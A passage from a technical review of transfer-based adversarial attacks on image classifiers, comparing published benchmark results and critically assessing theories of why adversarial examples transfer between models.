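where $x'$ is a clean image and $a$ is random. This resembles Admix, which blends pixels, but CFM blends at many layers. If the perturbation has raised a feature to 6 and the clean image has a value of 2, a blend with $a = 0.25$ gives 5. The perturbation has to produce the target class despite this interference, which according to *AutoAugment Input Transformation for Highly Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2023) reduces overfitting to the surrogate.

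### The 2026 re-test

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues tested these attacks in their benchmark, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16, and 300 steps for the iterative attacks. Their published averages include results on the surrogate, so the last column gives averages without them. Everywhere is meant to put the target class in many small regions of the image at once. L2T, designed for untargeted attacks, learns which transformations to combine at each step.

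| Attack (%) | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Swin | Adversarially trained model | Average, 13 models | Average, 12 unseen models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0 | 6.2 | 4.3 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| Po+Trip | 100.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 4.3 |
| Logit | 57.2 | 22.8 | 10.5 | 0.1 | 14.8 | 11.2 |
| ODI | 98.8 | 21.3 | 16.9 | 0.0 | 21.9 | 15.4 |
| TTP | 71.1 | 71.8 | 30.5 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 26.5 |
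| CFM | 99.1 | 54.2 | 46.0 | 0.2 | 37.7 | 32.4 |
| OPS | 84.4 | 19.7 | 24.8 | 45.2 | 37.7 | 33.8 |
| Everywhere | 99.8 | 64.2 | 54.7 | 0.2 | 41.3 | 36.4 |
| M3D | 88.5 | 89.2 | 60.5 | 0.2 | 46.8 | 43.3 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 80.5 | 84.3 | 0.2 | 56.6 | 53.0 |

The logit attack's score needs particular caution, because the attack reached the target class on its own surrogate only 57.2% of the time. An iterative attack with 300 steps and full access to the surrogate's gradients should nearly always succeed on that surrogate, as most of the others did. On VGG-16 the logit attack scored 22.8%, compared with 62.7% in Zhao and colleagues' test.

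The setup may be responsible. Wang and colleagues recommend newer, more robust ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation. But if every attack used the same weights, they can't be the whole explanation, because Po+Trip and CFM worked well on the surrogate. The calibrated version from *Logit Margin Matters* had a similar problem, reaching only 56.5% on the surrogate.

SU did worse than ODI here, although the SU paper had reported the reverse. That paper tested SU in combination with DI and TI, while the benchmark by default builds such attacks on MI-FGSM alone. If SU and Po+Trip ran without DI, Zhao and colleagues' results would predict their low scores.

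Two of the benchmark's conclusions don't fit its results. Wang and colleagues conclude that attacking intermediate features consistently works better than attacking logits. But a method that fine-tunes examples in feature space averaged 13.3%, less than the logit attack, and ILPD, a strong untargeted feature attack, averaged only 1.6%. Po+Trip, which they count as a feature attack, actually works on logits, and it also averaged less than the logit attack. They also conclude that transformations designed for targeted attacks generally beat those designed for untargeted ones, yet L2T, an untargeted transformation, had the highest average of any method in the targeted tests. The best method in the ensemble group, SASD-WS, which retrains the surrogate to flatten its loss, averaged 42.2%.

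M3D's lead over CFM is also hard to interpret because M3D, unlike CFM, requires training a generator. Wang and colleagues themselves advise against directly comparing different categories of attack.

Against the adversarially trained model, the logit attack, ODI, CFM, M3D and L2T all scored 0.2% or less, while OPS scored 45.2%. At each step, OPS averages gradients over many combinations of a random transformation and a random perturbation. The version that *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) builds on computes $N_p \times N_e + 1$ gradients per step for $N_p$ transformations and $N_e$ perturbations.

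That result is part of a strange pattern, though it would be a breakthrough if it held up. OPS produced the target class more than twice as often on the adversarially trained model as on the undefended VGG-16 (19.7%), and succeeded only 13.0% of the time on a vision transformer. It also scored 36.3% to 70.0% on the benchmark's four other defences, well above its scores on most ordinary models.

In the benchmark's untargeted tests, even I-FGSM made the adversarially trained model give a wrong label 39.7% of the time, probably because that model misclassifies many clean images. OPS's targeted rate of 45.2% is suspiciously close to this. The tests on defended models may have counted any wrong label as a success for OPS, not just the chosen one. Until someone repeats them, the OPS result is weak evidence that targeted attacks can get past adversarial training.

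## Why adversarial examples transfer

An untargeted example often fools an unseen model, but a targeted one rarely makes that model give the chosen label. A theory of transfer should explain both. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the oldest theory, that examples transfer because perturbations line up with a model's weights and different models learn similar weights. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, illustrates this with two logistic regression models trained on different images of 3s and 7s. But *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that Liu and colleagues found this explanation fails for ImageNet models. Later theories are based on gradients, decision boundaries or patterns in the training data.

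### The first-order account

In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived a formula for how much a perturbation raises the loss of a model it wasn't made on. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the loss gradients of the surrogate and target models at the clean image.

1. Over a short distance, the target model's loss is nearly linear, so $J_t(x+\delta) \approx J_t(x) + \delta \cdot g_t$.
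2. An attacker who has only the surrogate, and who may move the image by a total length $\varepsilon$, raises the surrogate's loss most with $\delta = \varepsilon\, g_s/\|g_s\|_2$.
3. Substituting this into the first step gives

$$\Delta J_t \approx \varepsilon\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|_2} = \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker would have $\cos\theta = 1$, so the cosine is the share of the white-box increase that carries over. If the target model's gradient has length 2, the cosine is 0.3 and $\varepsilon = 1$, the loss rises by about 0.6 instead of 2. If the model's answer changes only when the loss has risen by 0.9, the attacker needs $\varepsilon = 1.5$.

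Under the usual per-pixel budget, the step is $\varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(g_s)$ and the target's loss rises by about $\varepsilon \operatorname{sign}(g_s) \cdot g_t$. The earlier example of two linear classifiers used this calculation to show that $1.3\varepsilon$ of a possible $2.3\varepsilon$ transferred.

Adversarial examples can transfer between ImageNet models even though the cosines between the models' gradients are close to zero. For an image with 268,203 pixel values, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about $1/\sqrt{268{,}203}$, or 0.002, with any given gradient. A perturbation with a cosine of 0.05 therefore raises the loss about 25 times as fast as typical random noise of the same length.

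The formula fails when the gradient changes much along the way. If $\beta$ is the most the target model's gradient can change per unit of distance, then

$$\left|\Delta J_t - \varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2\cos\theta\right| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\varepsilon^2$$

With $\beta = 0.5$ and the numbers above, a step of length 1 raises the loss by between 0.35 and 0.85. For a step of length 3, the range is −0.45 to 4.05, so the formula no longer guarantees an increase. I-FGSM complicates this further because it stops following the direction of the first gradient after one step.

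Demontis and colleagues tested the account on classifiers that tell handwritten 8s from 9s. They trained a strongly and a weakly regularised version of each of six kinds of classifier, including support vector machines, small neural networks and random forests. Regularisation penalises complexity during training. They trained the surrogates and target models on separate sets of 5,900 images and repeated the experiment ten times.

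The cosine between the surrogate's and the target's gradients correlated with how close the transfer attack came to the white-box attack. For each type of classifier with gradients, the weakly regularised version had larger gradients and was easier to fool. The strongly regularised versions made better surrogates on average, even with only a fifth of the surrogate training data. Their losses also changed less when the models were retrained on other samples, so an attack was less likely to end at a maximum specific to one surrogate. Tests on Android malware detectors gave similar results.

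These were small two-class models, much simpler than ImageNet networks. Gradient size predicted vulnerability only among classifiers of the same kind. One logistic regression model had the largest gradients but wasn't the easiest to fool, perhaps because the formula gives the rise in loss and not how large a rise would change the model's answer. More importantly, the account takes the cosine between gradients as given and doesn't explain why separately trained models should have gradients that point even slightly the same way.

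### Decision boundaries that lie close together

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, looked for an answer in the shape of the regions that models misclassify. They began by counting how many perpendicular directions lead from an image to an adversarial example. If a wrong answer requires the loss to rise by $\gamma$, the linear approximation allows

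$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\,\|g_s\|_2}$$

such directions, up to the number of pixels. (The paper prints $\alpha$ upside down.) With a gradient of length 2, a budget of 5 and a required rise of 1.5, $\alpha$ is 0.15 and there are 44 directions. If two models each have many such directions, their misclassified regions are more likely to overlap.

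On MNIST, with perturbations of length up to 5, they found these averages per image:

| Networks | Directions that fool the surrogate | Of these, directions that fool the target model | Random mixtures of the directions that fool the target model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 89 |
| CNNs | 15.18 | 2.24 | 63 |

The figure of about 25 shared dimensions in the abstract of "The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" comes from fully connected networks. The CNNs, which are closer to the models in later transfer research, shared only about two. A perturbation of length 5 also changes MNIST pixels by a root mean square of about 46 on the 0 to 255 scale, nearly three times the usual ImageNet budget.

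Tramèr and colleagues then measured the distance from each image to the decision boundaries of different models, moving towards an adversarial example, towards the nearest image of another class, and in random directions. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the first boundary. The boundaries were therefore close to each other even in directions that no attacker had chosen.

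For one pair of neural networks, the surrogate's decision boundary was 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the average gap between the two networks' boundaries was 0.32. Adversarial training of the second network widened the gap to 0.63. An attacker would then need a perturbation of about 2.27 to cross both boundaries, which is less than half the budget of 5.

This might suggest that any two accurate but fragile models share adversarial examples. The same group found partial support for that idea using a perturbation that needs no surrogate. They moved images of 3s towards the average 7, and 7s towards the average 3, by a distance of 4. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a fully connected network and from 99.9% to 76% for a CNN. Some transfer can therefore come simply from the difference between the average images of two classes.

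"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" (2017) also describes a case where transfer fails. Two central pixels were altered to have opposite signs in every image of a 3 and the same sign in every image of a 7. Neither pixel is informative by itself, so a linear model can't use the change. A quadratic model can multiply the two values and classify every image correctly. Before the change, adversarial examples had transferred between linear and quadratic models more than 60% of the time. Afterwards, both models were still easy to fool, but the perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. The dataset is artificial, but the result shows that adversarial examples don't always transfer between vulnerable models trained on the same data, because transfer depends on which patterns the models have learned.

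### Fragile patterns in the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that different models learn many of the same patterns, including some that people can't see. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, so a feature isn't tied to a particular network. With two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average, $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] > 0$. It is non-robust if an attacker's small perturbations can remove or reverse that agreement. For instance, if the average is 0.2 and a perturbation can always lower $y f(x)$ by 0.5, the average under attack is −0.3.

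Their explanation of transfer has four steps:

1. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, however fragile.
2. Ordinary datasets contain fragile patterns that predict the label well.
3. Models trained on data from the same source learn many of the same ones.
4. A perturbation that reverses these patterns for one model therefore reverses them for others.

To test the second step, they perturbed each training image until a standard network gave it a chosen wrong label, then relabelled it with that wrong label. To a person, the new training set looks entirely mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary images with their correct labels:

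| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) | Restricted ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed, wrong label fixed for each class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row, every cat might be labeled "dog", so a network that relied on visible patterns would classify real cats as dogs. The new network still classified many images correctly, so it must have learned something predictive from the perturbations.

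Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, objected that the perturbations might also contain faint traces of ordinary, visible patterns. When the wrong labels were random, he attributed at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy to these traces. The objection applies less to the experiment with fixed wrong labels, because there the strong visible patterns all point to the wrong class and should outweigh any faint traces.

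Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on examples made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these examples were also the ones the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. This fits the third and fourth steps, although five architectures is a small sample.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, replied with adversarial examples that have neither property. His attack on a network $f$ minimises

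$$J\left(f(x^{adv}), y^t\right) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} J\left(f_i(x^{adv}), y\right)$$

The first term pushes $f$ towards predicting the target class, while the second keeps ten other networks predicting the true label. All the networks were ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and the perturbation budget was 8.

| Measure (%) | Ordinary targeted attack | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Success on the attacked network | 99.6 | 98.6 |
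| Success on a newly trained network | 52.1 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy of a network trained on the relabelled examples | 23.7 | 2.5 |

A network can be fragile in ways that other networks are not. Nakkiran showed that this can happen even when the data have no fragile patterns. He trained a ResNet-18 to tell black squares from white ones, with slight pixel noise and about 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on this task, but the network fitted the wrong labels so closely that a change of 0.01 per pixel fooled it on almost every test image.

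In a reply published with Nakkiran's article, Ilyas and colleagues said they had never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They added that his results strengthened the link with transfer, because the examples that didn't transfer also taught a new network nothing useful. But his attack removes whatever ten similar networks respond to, so we should expect that an eleventh can't learn from what is left. The result does more to separate examples that transfer from those that don't than to explain why the first kind transfers. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls the kind that doesn't transfer "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one set of weights.

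Transfer between unrelated datasets is harder to explain with this theory. Nakka and Salzmann used a chest X-ray model to attack ImageNet classifiers. The theory can explain why those attacks transferred only if the two kinds of model share very general patterns, or if the X-ray model started from ImageNet weights.

*Defense That Attacks* (2025) extends the idea of shared patterns to adversarially trained models. Its maps of influential pixels suggest that ordinary models rely on small regions, which makes a perturbation specific to one model, while adversarially trained models rely on broader, more recognisable regions that they share. Perturbations still transfer well between ordinary models with closely related architectures, such as DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-201.

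### Smoothness and similar gradients

*TRS* (2021) returns to gradients and argues that a low cosine doesn't prevent transfer unless the models are also smooth, meaning that $\beta$ is small. An invented pair of losses shows why:

$$J_s = x_1, \qquad J_t = x_1 + 0.01\sin(2000\,x_2)$$

The gradients are $(1, 0)$ and $(1,\ 20\cos(2000\,x_2))$. Their cosine similarity is below 0.1 at about two thirds of all points, and a finer ripple would bring it closer to zero. But the losses never differ by more than 0.01, so any perturbation that raises one by 1 raises the other by between 0.98 and 1.02. This is possible only because the gradient of $J_t$ changes very quickly, with a $\beta$ of 40,000.

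A smooth model cannot have such a ripple. If the gradients are orthogonal, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, then by the error limit given earlier, a step along the surrogate's gradient can raise the target model's loss by at most 0.25. Smoothness therefore increases the distance over which similar gradients produce transfer and orthogonal gradients prevent it.

*TRS* turns this into limits on the probability of transfer. For a targeted attack that always works on the surrogate, and two models that classify every clean image correctly, its lower limit reduces to

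$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \ge 1 - \frac{\varepsilon + c_s}{\varepsilon + c_t} - \frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon + c_t}\sqrt{2 - 2S}$$

$S$ is the smallest cosine between the two models' gradients over all inputs. The terms $c_s$ and $c_t$ depend on how far the attack lowers each model's loss and include a correction for curvature.

The lower bound rises with $S$, as the theory requires, but it guarantees very little. The paper treats $c_t$ as small, and $c_s$ is at least $-\varepsilon$ here. With $c_t = 0$, the bound is at most $1 - \sqrt{2-2S}$, which is positive only if $S$ exceeds 0.5. The theorem is useful for identifying which quantities matter, but it gives no guarantee for the attacks researchers actually run on ImageNet models, because those models have cosines near zero.

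*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) measured the same two quantities in surrogates with different amounts of adversarial training. As the training budget grew from zero, smoothness improved quickly while gradient similarity fell slowly. At larger budgets, smoothness nearly stopped improving but similarity kept falling. The paper uses these measurements to explain why slightly robust surrogates work best. The researchers fitted that explanation to results they already had and present it only as a possible cause.

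### Which wrong label?

These theories are often compatible, since shared patterns could produce similar gradients and nearby boundaries. They do lead to different expectations, though:

| Theory | Distinctive prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | Transfer can be easier in one direction, because the cosine is the same both ways but the gradients' lengths differ | Szegedy and colleagues' digit networks fooled each other 20.3% of the time one way and 6.6% the other |
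| Nearby boundaries | A perturbation transfers once it overshoots the surrogate's boundary by more than the gap, even in a direction no attacker chose | Small gaps in adversarial, ordinary and random directions on MNIST |
| Shared fragile patterns | Examples that transfer can teach a new network to classify clean images | Five architectures trained on a ResNet-50's examples |
| Smoothness with similarity | Making two models smoother reduces transfer if their gradients are orthogonal | Follows from the upper limit in *TRS*, but ImageNet models are rarely smooth enough to test it |

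The wrong labels provide another test. If a perturbation adds patterns typical of dogs to a picture of a cat, other models should also tend to classify the picture as a dog. Gradient alignment on the true label's loss implies only that they become less likely to classify it as a cat.

*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) measured transfer between networks that differed only in their random starting weights. On CIFAR-10, an example fooled another network 36% of the time and produced the surrogate's wrong label 23% of the time. So about 64% of the examples that fooled the other network led to the same mistake, compared with 11% if it had picked among the nine wrong labels at random. On MNIST, the two rates were 8% and 2%, so the share was 25%.

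Models agree on the wrong class much less often on ImageNet, as Liu and colleagues' early targeted attacks showed, and *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many studies never check which wrong class the model predicts. Models may share much of the evidence they use for the true class but less of the evidence they use for any particular wrong class. The evidence for wrong classes must still overlap somewhat, at least between related CNNs, because the 300-step logit attack usually reached the target class on DenseNet-121.

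### Predicting a single example

These theories all concern averages, but an attacker may get only one attempt. Katzir and Elovici argued that nobody can reliably predict whether a particular example will fool a particular unseen model. They gave the attacker the target model's architecture, training method and training data, and kept only the random starting weights secret.

In their main test, Katzir and Elovici trained two VGG-19 surrogates and 100 target models on CIFAR-10. They made matching adversarial examples on the two surrogates, using the same attack settings, and found that both had the same result on a given target model about 80% of the time. When they left out the examples that fooled none of the target models, agreement fell to 27%, or 14% if the target model also had to give the same wrong label as the surrogate. These low figures somewhat overstate the difficulty of predicting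 transfer, because both surrogates had correctly indicated failure for every example left out.

The MNIST results suggest that whether an example transfers is partly predictable. Transfer rates varied much less between perturbations of the same image (standard deviation 0.02) than across all images and perturbations (0.18). An attacker who can choose the image could therefore look for one whose examples fool several held-out models. This works less well when the target is a different kind of model. The correlation between an example's success on CNNs and its success on random forests was only 0.24.

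The choice of attack limits the conclusion more seriously. Katzir and Elovici used a method that leaves each example right next to the surrogate's decision boundary, so a slight shift in the boundary determines whether it transfers. Most transfer attacks use the largest perturbation allowed and end well past the boundary. In Tramèr and colleagues' measurements, a perturbation of length 5 was more than twice as long as needed to cross both boundaries, so a slight shift would have made no difference.

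*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) still cites the study as showing that reliable prediction is nearly impossible. The claim is well supported for examples close to the boundary, but the study's experiments didn't test the full-budget attacks that produce the highest transfer rates.

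## How far success rates rose, and how they were measured

In their own papers, variance tuning, Admix and NAA beat MI-FGSM's success rate on Inception v4 by 28, 39 and 44 percentage points. All three used Inception v3 as the surrogate, a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. These gains can't be added together, since adding them to the 43.6% that MI-FGSM scored in the first two papers would give about 155%. Each paper measured its gain from the same low starting point, and the methods fix some of the same problems.

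Those three papers used the same settings, but other papers' settings differed. TAP's main results came from five steps and LinBP's from 300. ILPD used a perturbation budget of 8, and AdaEA attacked small CNNs and transformers together. A paper's highest success rate also often comes from combining several methods and surrogates.

### One surrogate, thirteen models

The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues removes most of these differences. They shrank 1,000 ImageNet-style images to 224 pixels wide and made adversarial examples on a ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 16 and ten steps. They tested these on five defences and eight undefended models: four CNNs, including the surrogate, and four transformers. Methods that don't replace the optimiser ran on top of MI-FGSM, so the scores for DI, Admix, SSA and SIA include the effect of momentum.

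The third column below excludes the surrogate, ResNet-50, because an attack that fooled only that model, every time, would still average a 7.7% success rate over all 13 models.

| Attack (%) | Average, 13 models | Average, 12 unseen models | Swin transformer | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 27.7 | 21.7 | 15.7 | 39.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 38.3 | 33.1 | 28.1 | 40.6 |
| DI | 49.6 | 45.6 | 45.3 | 41.4 |
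| Variance tuning | 52.7 | 48.8 | 53.5 | 41.9 |
| Admix | 56.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 41.8 |
| SSA | 68.7 | 66.3 | 75.7 | 46.0 |
| PGN | 70.6 | 68.2 | 73.6 | 49.0 |
| SIA | 71.1 | 68.8 | 83.6 | 44.0 |

Between I-FGSM and the best attacks of 2023, the average success rate on the seven unseen models without defences rose from 19.6% to 81.0%. The success rate on Swin rose more than fivefold. The attacks used one surrogate of an older design, and their targets included transformers that didn't exist when the field began.

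The benchmark also reproduces the puzzling result that started this research. One-step FGSM fooled the surrogate only 49.2% of the time, yet it had a higher success rate than I-FGSM on all 12 unseen models, where it averaged 28.7%.

Some attacks not in the table scored even higher. OPS reached 91.2% over the 13 models and 96.3% on Swin, and DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate, averaged 86.4%.

### Counting mistakes the model makes anyway

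The rates in the last column of the table vary little. The adversarially trained model gave a wrong label 39.7% of the time under I-FGSM and 49.0% under PGN. These rates include images the model mislabels with no attack, so the 39.7% doesn't show that I-FGSM worked better here than on an undefended Swin, where its rate was 15.7%.

Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as a success, including wrong labels the model would also have given the clean image. Their lowest untargeted score against this model was 38.4%, from a generator called ADA, and dozens of quite different attacks scored between 39% and 42%. The model's error rate on clean images is therefore probably close to 38%.

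If $s$ is the measured success rate and $e$ is the error rate on clean images, and if attacks never accidentally correct a mistake, the share of correctly classified images that an attack spoils is

$$\frac{s - e}{1 - e}$$

With $e = 38\%$, this comes to $1.7/62$, about 3%, for I-FGSM and $11/62$, about 18%, for PGN. The raw figures therefore overstate the success of both attacks and obscure most of the difference between them. Both results depend heavily on the assumed error, especially the one for I-FGSM.

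A reported success rate can include images that the model would misclassify without any attack. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 23 attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*. One of their adversarially trained models misclassified 22.2% of the clean images and 22.1% of the images altered by PGD, the plain iterative attack. PGD's "success rate" of 22.1% therefore reflected no increase in error. Apart from one attack that used a robust surrogate, none of the 23 pushed that model's error above 26.0%.

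### Newer attacks that lost to older ones

The table contains only attacks that did well, so its steady climb from 21.7% to 68.8% makes progress look steadier than it was. Wang and colleagues list 21 gradient-based attacks after variance tuning, in order of publication, and ten of them had lower average success rates than variance tuning. One of the ten, AI-FGTM, averaged 36.3%, less than even MI-FGSM. Of the 15 image transformations listed after DEM, seven did worse than DEM.

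The ensemble results are more awkward. Here the attacker used four CNNs at once, and those four also count towards the published averages. Over the nine remaining models, the plain ensemble averaged 52.2%, against 27.7% for MI-FGSM from the ResNet-50 alone. Three extra surrogates therefore helped a great deal, but the clever ways of combining them mostly didn't:

| Attack on four surrogates | Average on nine unseen models (%) |
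|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 52.2 |
| AdaEA | 52.6 |
| SVRE | 51.4 |
| CWA | 43.2 |

Wang and colleagues nonetheless conclude that methods which adjust the weights or regularise the gradients outperform plain averaging, citing these three and a fourth, SMER. In their published averages, only AdaEA beats the plain ensemble, by 0.3 points.

Many papers reported improvements that a common test doesn't reproduce. Wang and colleagues blame unfair comparisons, but unsuitable benchmark settings could explain some cases. In the 2026 benchmark, NAA averaged only 40.5%, about two points above MI-FGSM, and fooled its own surrogate just 84.7% of the time. Zhao and colleagues also made NAA examples on a ResNet-50, but with more steps, and fooled Inception v3 85.0% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the same pairing in the benchmark.

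### Equal copies

Many newer transformations average more gradients per step than the attacks they are compared with. To remove this advantage, Zhao and colleagues gave DI, TI, SIM, Admix and variance tuning the same number of random copies and removed momentum and other additions from each.

With Inception v3 as the surrogate, DI, the oldest of the five, did best against all three unseen CNNs. TI was often second. Every attack improved as the number of copies rose from one to five to 20, and the order at the top stayed the same. Their main test used a ResNet-50 surrogate, five copies and 50 steps:

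| Attack | Inception v3 (%) | DenseNet-121 (%) | VGG-19 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.6 | 79.6 | 72.7 |
| Admix | 53.4 | 86.7 | 83.5 |
| SIM | 61.8 | 93.8 | 85.6 |
| TI | 63.0 | 96.9 | 96.1 |
| Variance tuning | 67.1 | 95.4 | 92.5 |
| DI | 69.8 | 99.0 | 99.1 |

Admix, which beat the other transformations in its own paper, comes last of the five here. The test may slightly understate its performance, since the published version also averages over SIM's darkened copies, which the stripped-down version tested here presumably leaves out. TI does well. With random copies, it apparently shifts the image itself instead of using the usual shortcut of blurring the gradient. That shortcut may have removed much of TI's benefit against undefended models.

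Zhao and colleagues also recorded how low the target model ranked the true label among all classes, which is useful once success rates approach 100%. On DenseNet-121, DI succeeded 99.0% of the time, and the true label's average rank was 118th. IAA, which alters the surrogate's activation functions and skip connections, succeeded 99.5% of the time, and the average rank was 714th.

### What each attack costs

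The main computation in these attacks is taking gradients through the surrogate, so the number of gradients per image is a reasonable way to compare them. The counts below assume ten steps and the number of copies used in each method's paper. The success rates are the benchmark's averages over 12 unseen models.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Gradients per image | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
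| MI-FGSM | 1 | 10 | 33.1 |
| DI | 1 | 10 | 45.6 |
| SIM | 5 | 50 | 43.5 |
| Admix | 15 | 150 | 53.0 |
| Variance tuning | 21 | 210 | 48.8 |
| PGN | 40 | 400 | 68.2 |

DI's success rate was 12.5 points higher than MI-FGSM's, with no extra gradients. DI also beat SIM with a fifth of the computation and came within about three points of variance tuning with a twentieth. PGN's success rate was 22.6 points higher than DI's, but it needed 400 gradients per image instead of 10, or 400,000 instead of 10,000 for a set of 1,000 images.

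An attacker with one image to perturb wouldn't care about this difference. They would care about what DI could do with 400 gradients, for instance by averaging 40 random resizings at each step, and the benchmark doesn't include that test. The equal-copies experiment suggests that DI would close part of the gap. (The comparison in that paper's main test isn't equal either. DI had 250 gradients per image there and MI-FGSM had ten, because extra steps didn't help MI-FGSM.)

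*SoK* proposed comparing attacks by running time, mainly because an attacker has no reason to stop at ten or 40 steps if more would work better. Its experiments generated examples on four surrogates and gave each attack 30 minutes per batch of five images, or six minutes an image.

Comparing attacks by running time instead of number of steps changed their ranking. In a targeted attack on DenseNet-201, MIDI-FGSM (MI-FGSM with DI) did slightly worse than SMI-FGSM when both ran 100 steps, but each of its steps took about half as long. Given equal time, MIDI-FGSM did better, and its success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. It reached that rate in less time than Admix took to run 40 steps.

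Running time is an imperfect measure too, because it depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. The *SoK* results also come from only 100 images. For a success rate near 50%, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of about ten percentage points either way, compared with three for 1,000 images. Testing two attacks on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but small differences in this experiment are still weak evidence that one attack is better.

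A fixed limit of ten steps suits some attacks but severely weakens others, and the attacker can't tell from the surrogates when more steps stop helping. In the targeted test, success on the surrogates reached 100% almost at once, while success on the target model kept rising for hundreds of seconds. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, an untargeted attack peaked after about ten steps, although the loss on the surrogates kept rising to the end. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that untargeted momentum attacks converged within ten steps and sometimes got worse afterwards.

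*SoK* also found an unfair baseline among attacks that also query the target model. ODS-RGF, which used four surrogates, needed 1,242 queries on average. It had been compared with Square Attack, which used no surrogates and needed 2,317. *SoK* gave Square Attack the same four surrogates in the simplest way possible, by trying a transfer attack first and querying only for the images on which it failed. Square Attack's average fell to 117 queries.

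### More kinds of target model

Until about 2021, most papers tested transfer from one CNN to another. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) tested 12 attacks on 18 models, only four of which were ordinary CNNs. Seven were transformers. Four were spiking networks, whose units send a signal only when their accumulated input passes a threshold. The other three were dynamic networks, which process a small version of the image and then patches of it until the prediction is confident enough.

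The ranking of attacks depended on the type of target model. With a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, LinBP fooled VGG-16 91.5% of the time, compared with 85.4% for SGM, but on the transformer ViT-B/16 SGM succeeded 13.4% of the time and LinBP 9.5%. TI had a lower success rate than plain PGD on VGG-16 but two to four times PGD's rate on the dynamic networks. An attack that reduces interactions within the perturbation did better than the momentum attack on CNNs and transformers but worse on the other two types of target.

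Yu and colleagues also counted the examples that fooled all 18 models. The best attack using the ResNet-50 surrogate produced such examples for 1.22% of images. The highest rate from any surrogate was 5.56%, using DI on ViT-B/16, which seems to contradict the abstract's claim that no single example transfers to all popular models.

They read these low figures as proof that researchers had overestimated transferability. But the figures are low in large part because an example had to fool every model to count as a success. If an example had an independent 80% chance of fooling each of 17 unseen models, it would fool all of them only about 2% of the time. Most attackers need to fool only one target. By a less strict measure in the same paper, LinBP examples from the ResNet-50 fooled an average of 8.3 of the 18 models, including the surrogate. The low transfer to transformers is better evidence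 for their claim.

Even those low rates depend on the test, however. MI-FGSM from a ResNet-50 fooled a Swin 5.5% of the time in this evaluation and 28.1% of the time in the 2026 benchmark. The two teams may have used different sizes of Swin, but the disagreement isn't confined to transformers. These are the success rates that three teams reported for examples made on a ResNet-50 and tested on Inception v3, all with a budget of 16:

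| Attack (%) | Zhao and colleagues, 2022 | Yu and colleagues, 2023 | Wang and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 55.8 | 27.6 | 37.4 |
| NI-FGSM | 60.4 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
| TI | 63.0 | 14.2 | 38.9 |
| DI | 69.8 | 43.5 | 57.1 |
| Variance tuning | 67.1 | 25.0 | 57.3 |
| SGM | 57.0 | 42.5 | 45.9 |
| LinBP | 82.8 | 55.6 | 47.5 |

MI-FGSM's score in one column is twice its score in another, but the tests differed in several settings. The 2026 team combined TI, DI, SGM and LinBP with momentum, whereas the 2022 team ran each method alone for 50 steps. The 2023 team counted only examples that had fooled the surrogate, which nearly all had. Inception v3 also received images 299 pixels wide in the 2022 and 2023 tests, and 224 pixels wide in the 2026 test.

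NI-FGSM, DI, SGM and LinBP beat MI-FGSM in every column, so the direction of those results held. Variance tuning beat MI-FGSM by 20 points in 2026 and by 11 in 2022, but lost to it in 2023, when it did worse on 16 of 17 unseen models. In that evaluation it also fooled its own surrogate slightly less often than MI-FGSM did. The gap was larger with a ViT-B/16 surrogate, 95.1% against 100%, so unsuitable settings are a likely cause.

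### How visible the perturbations are

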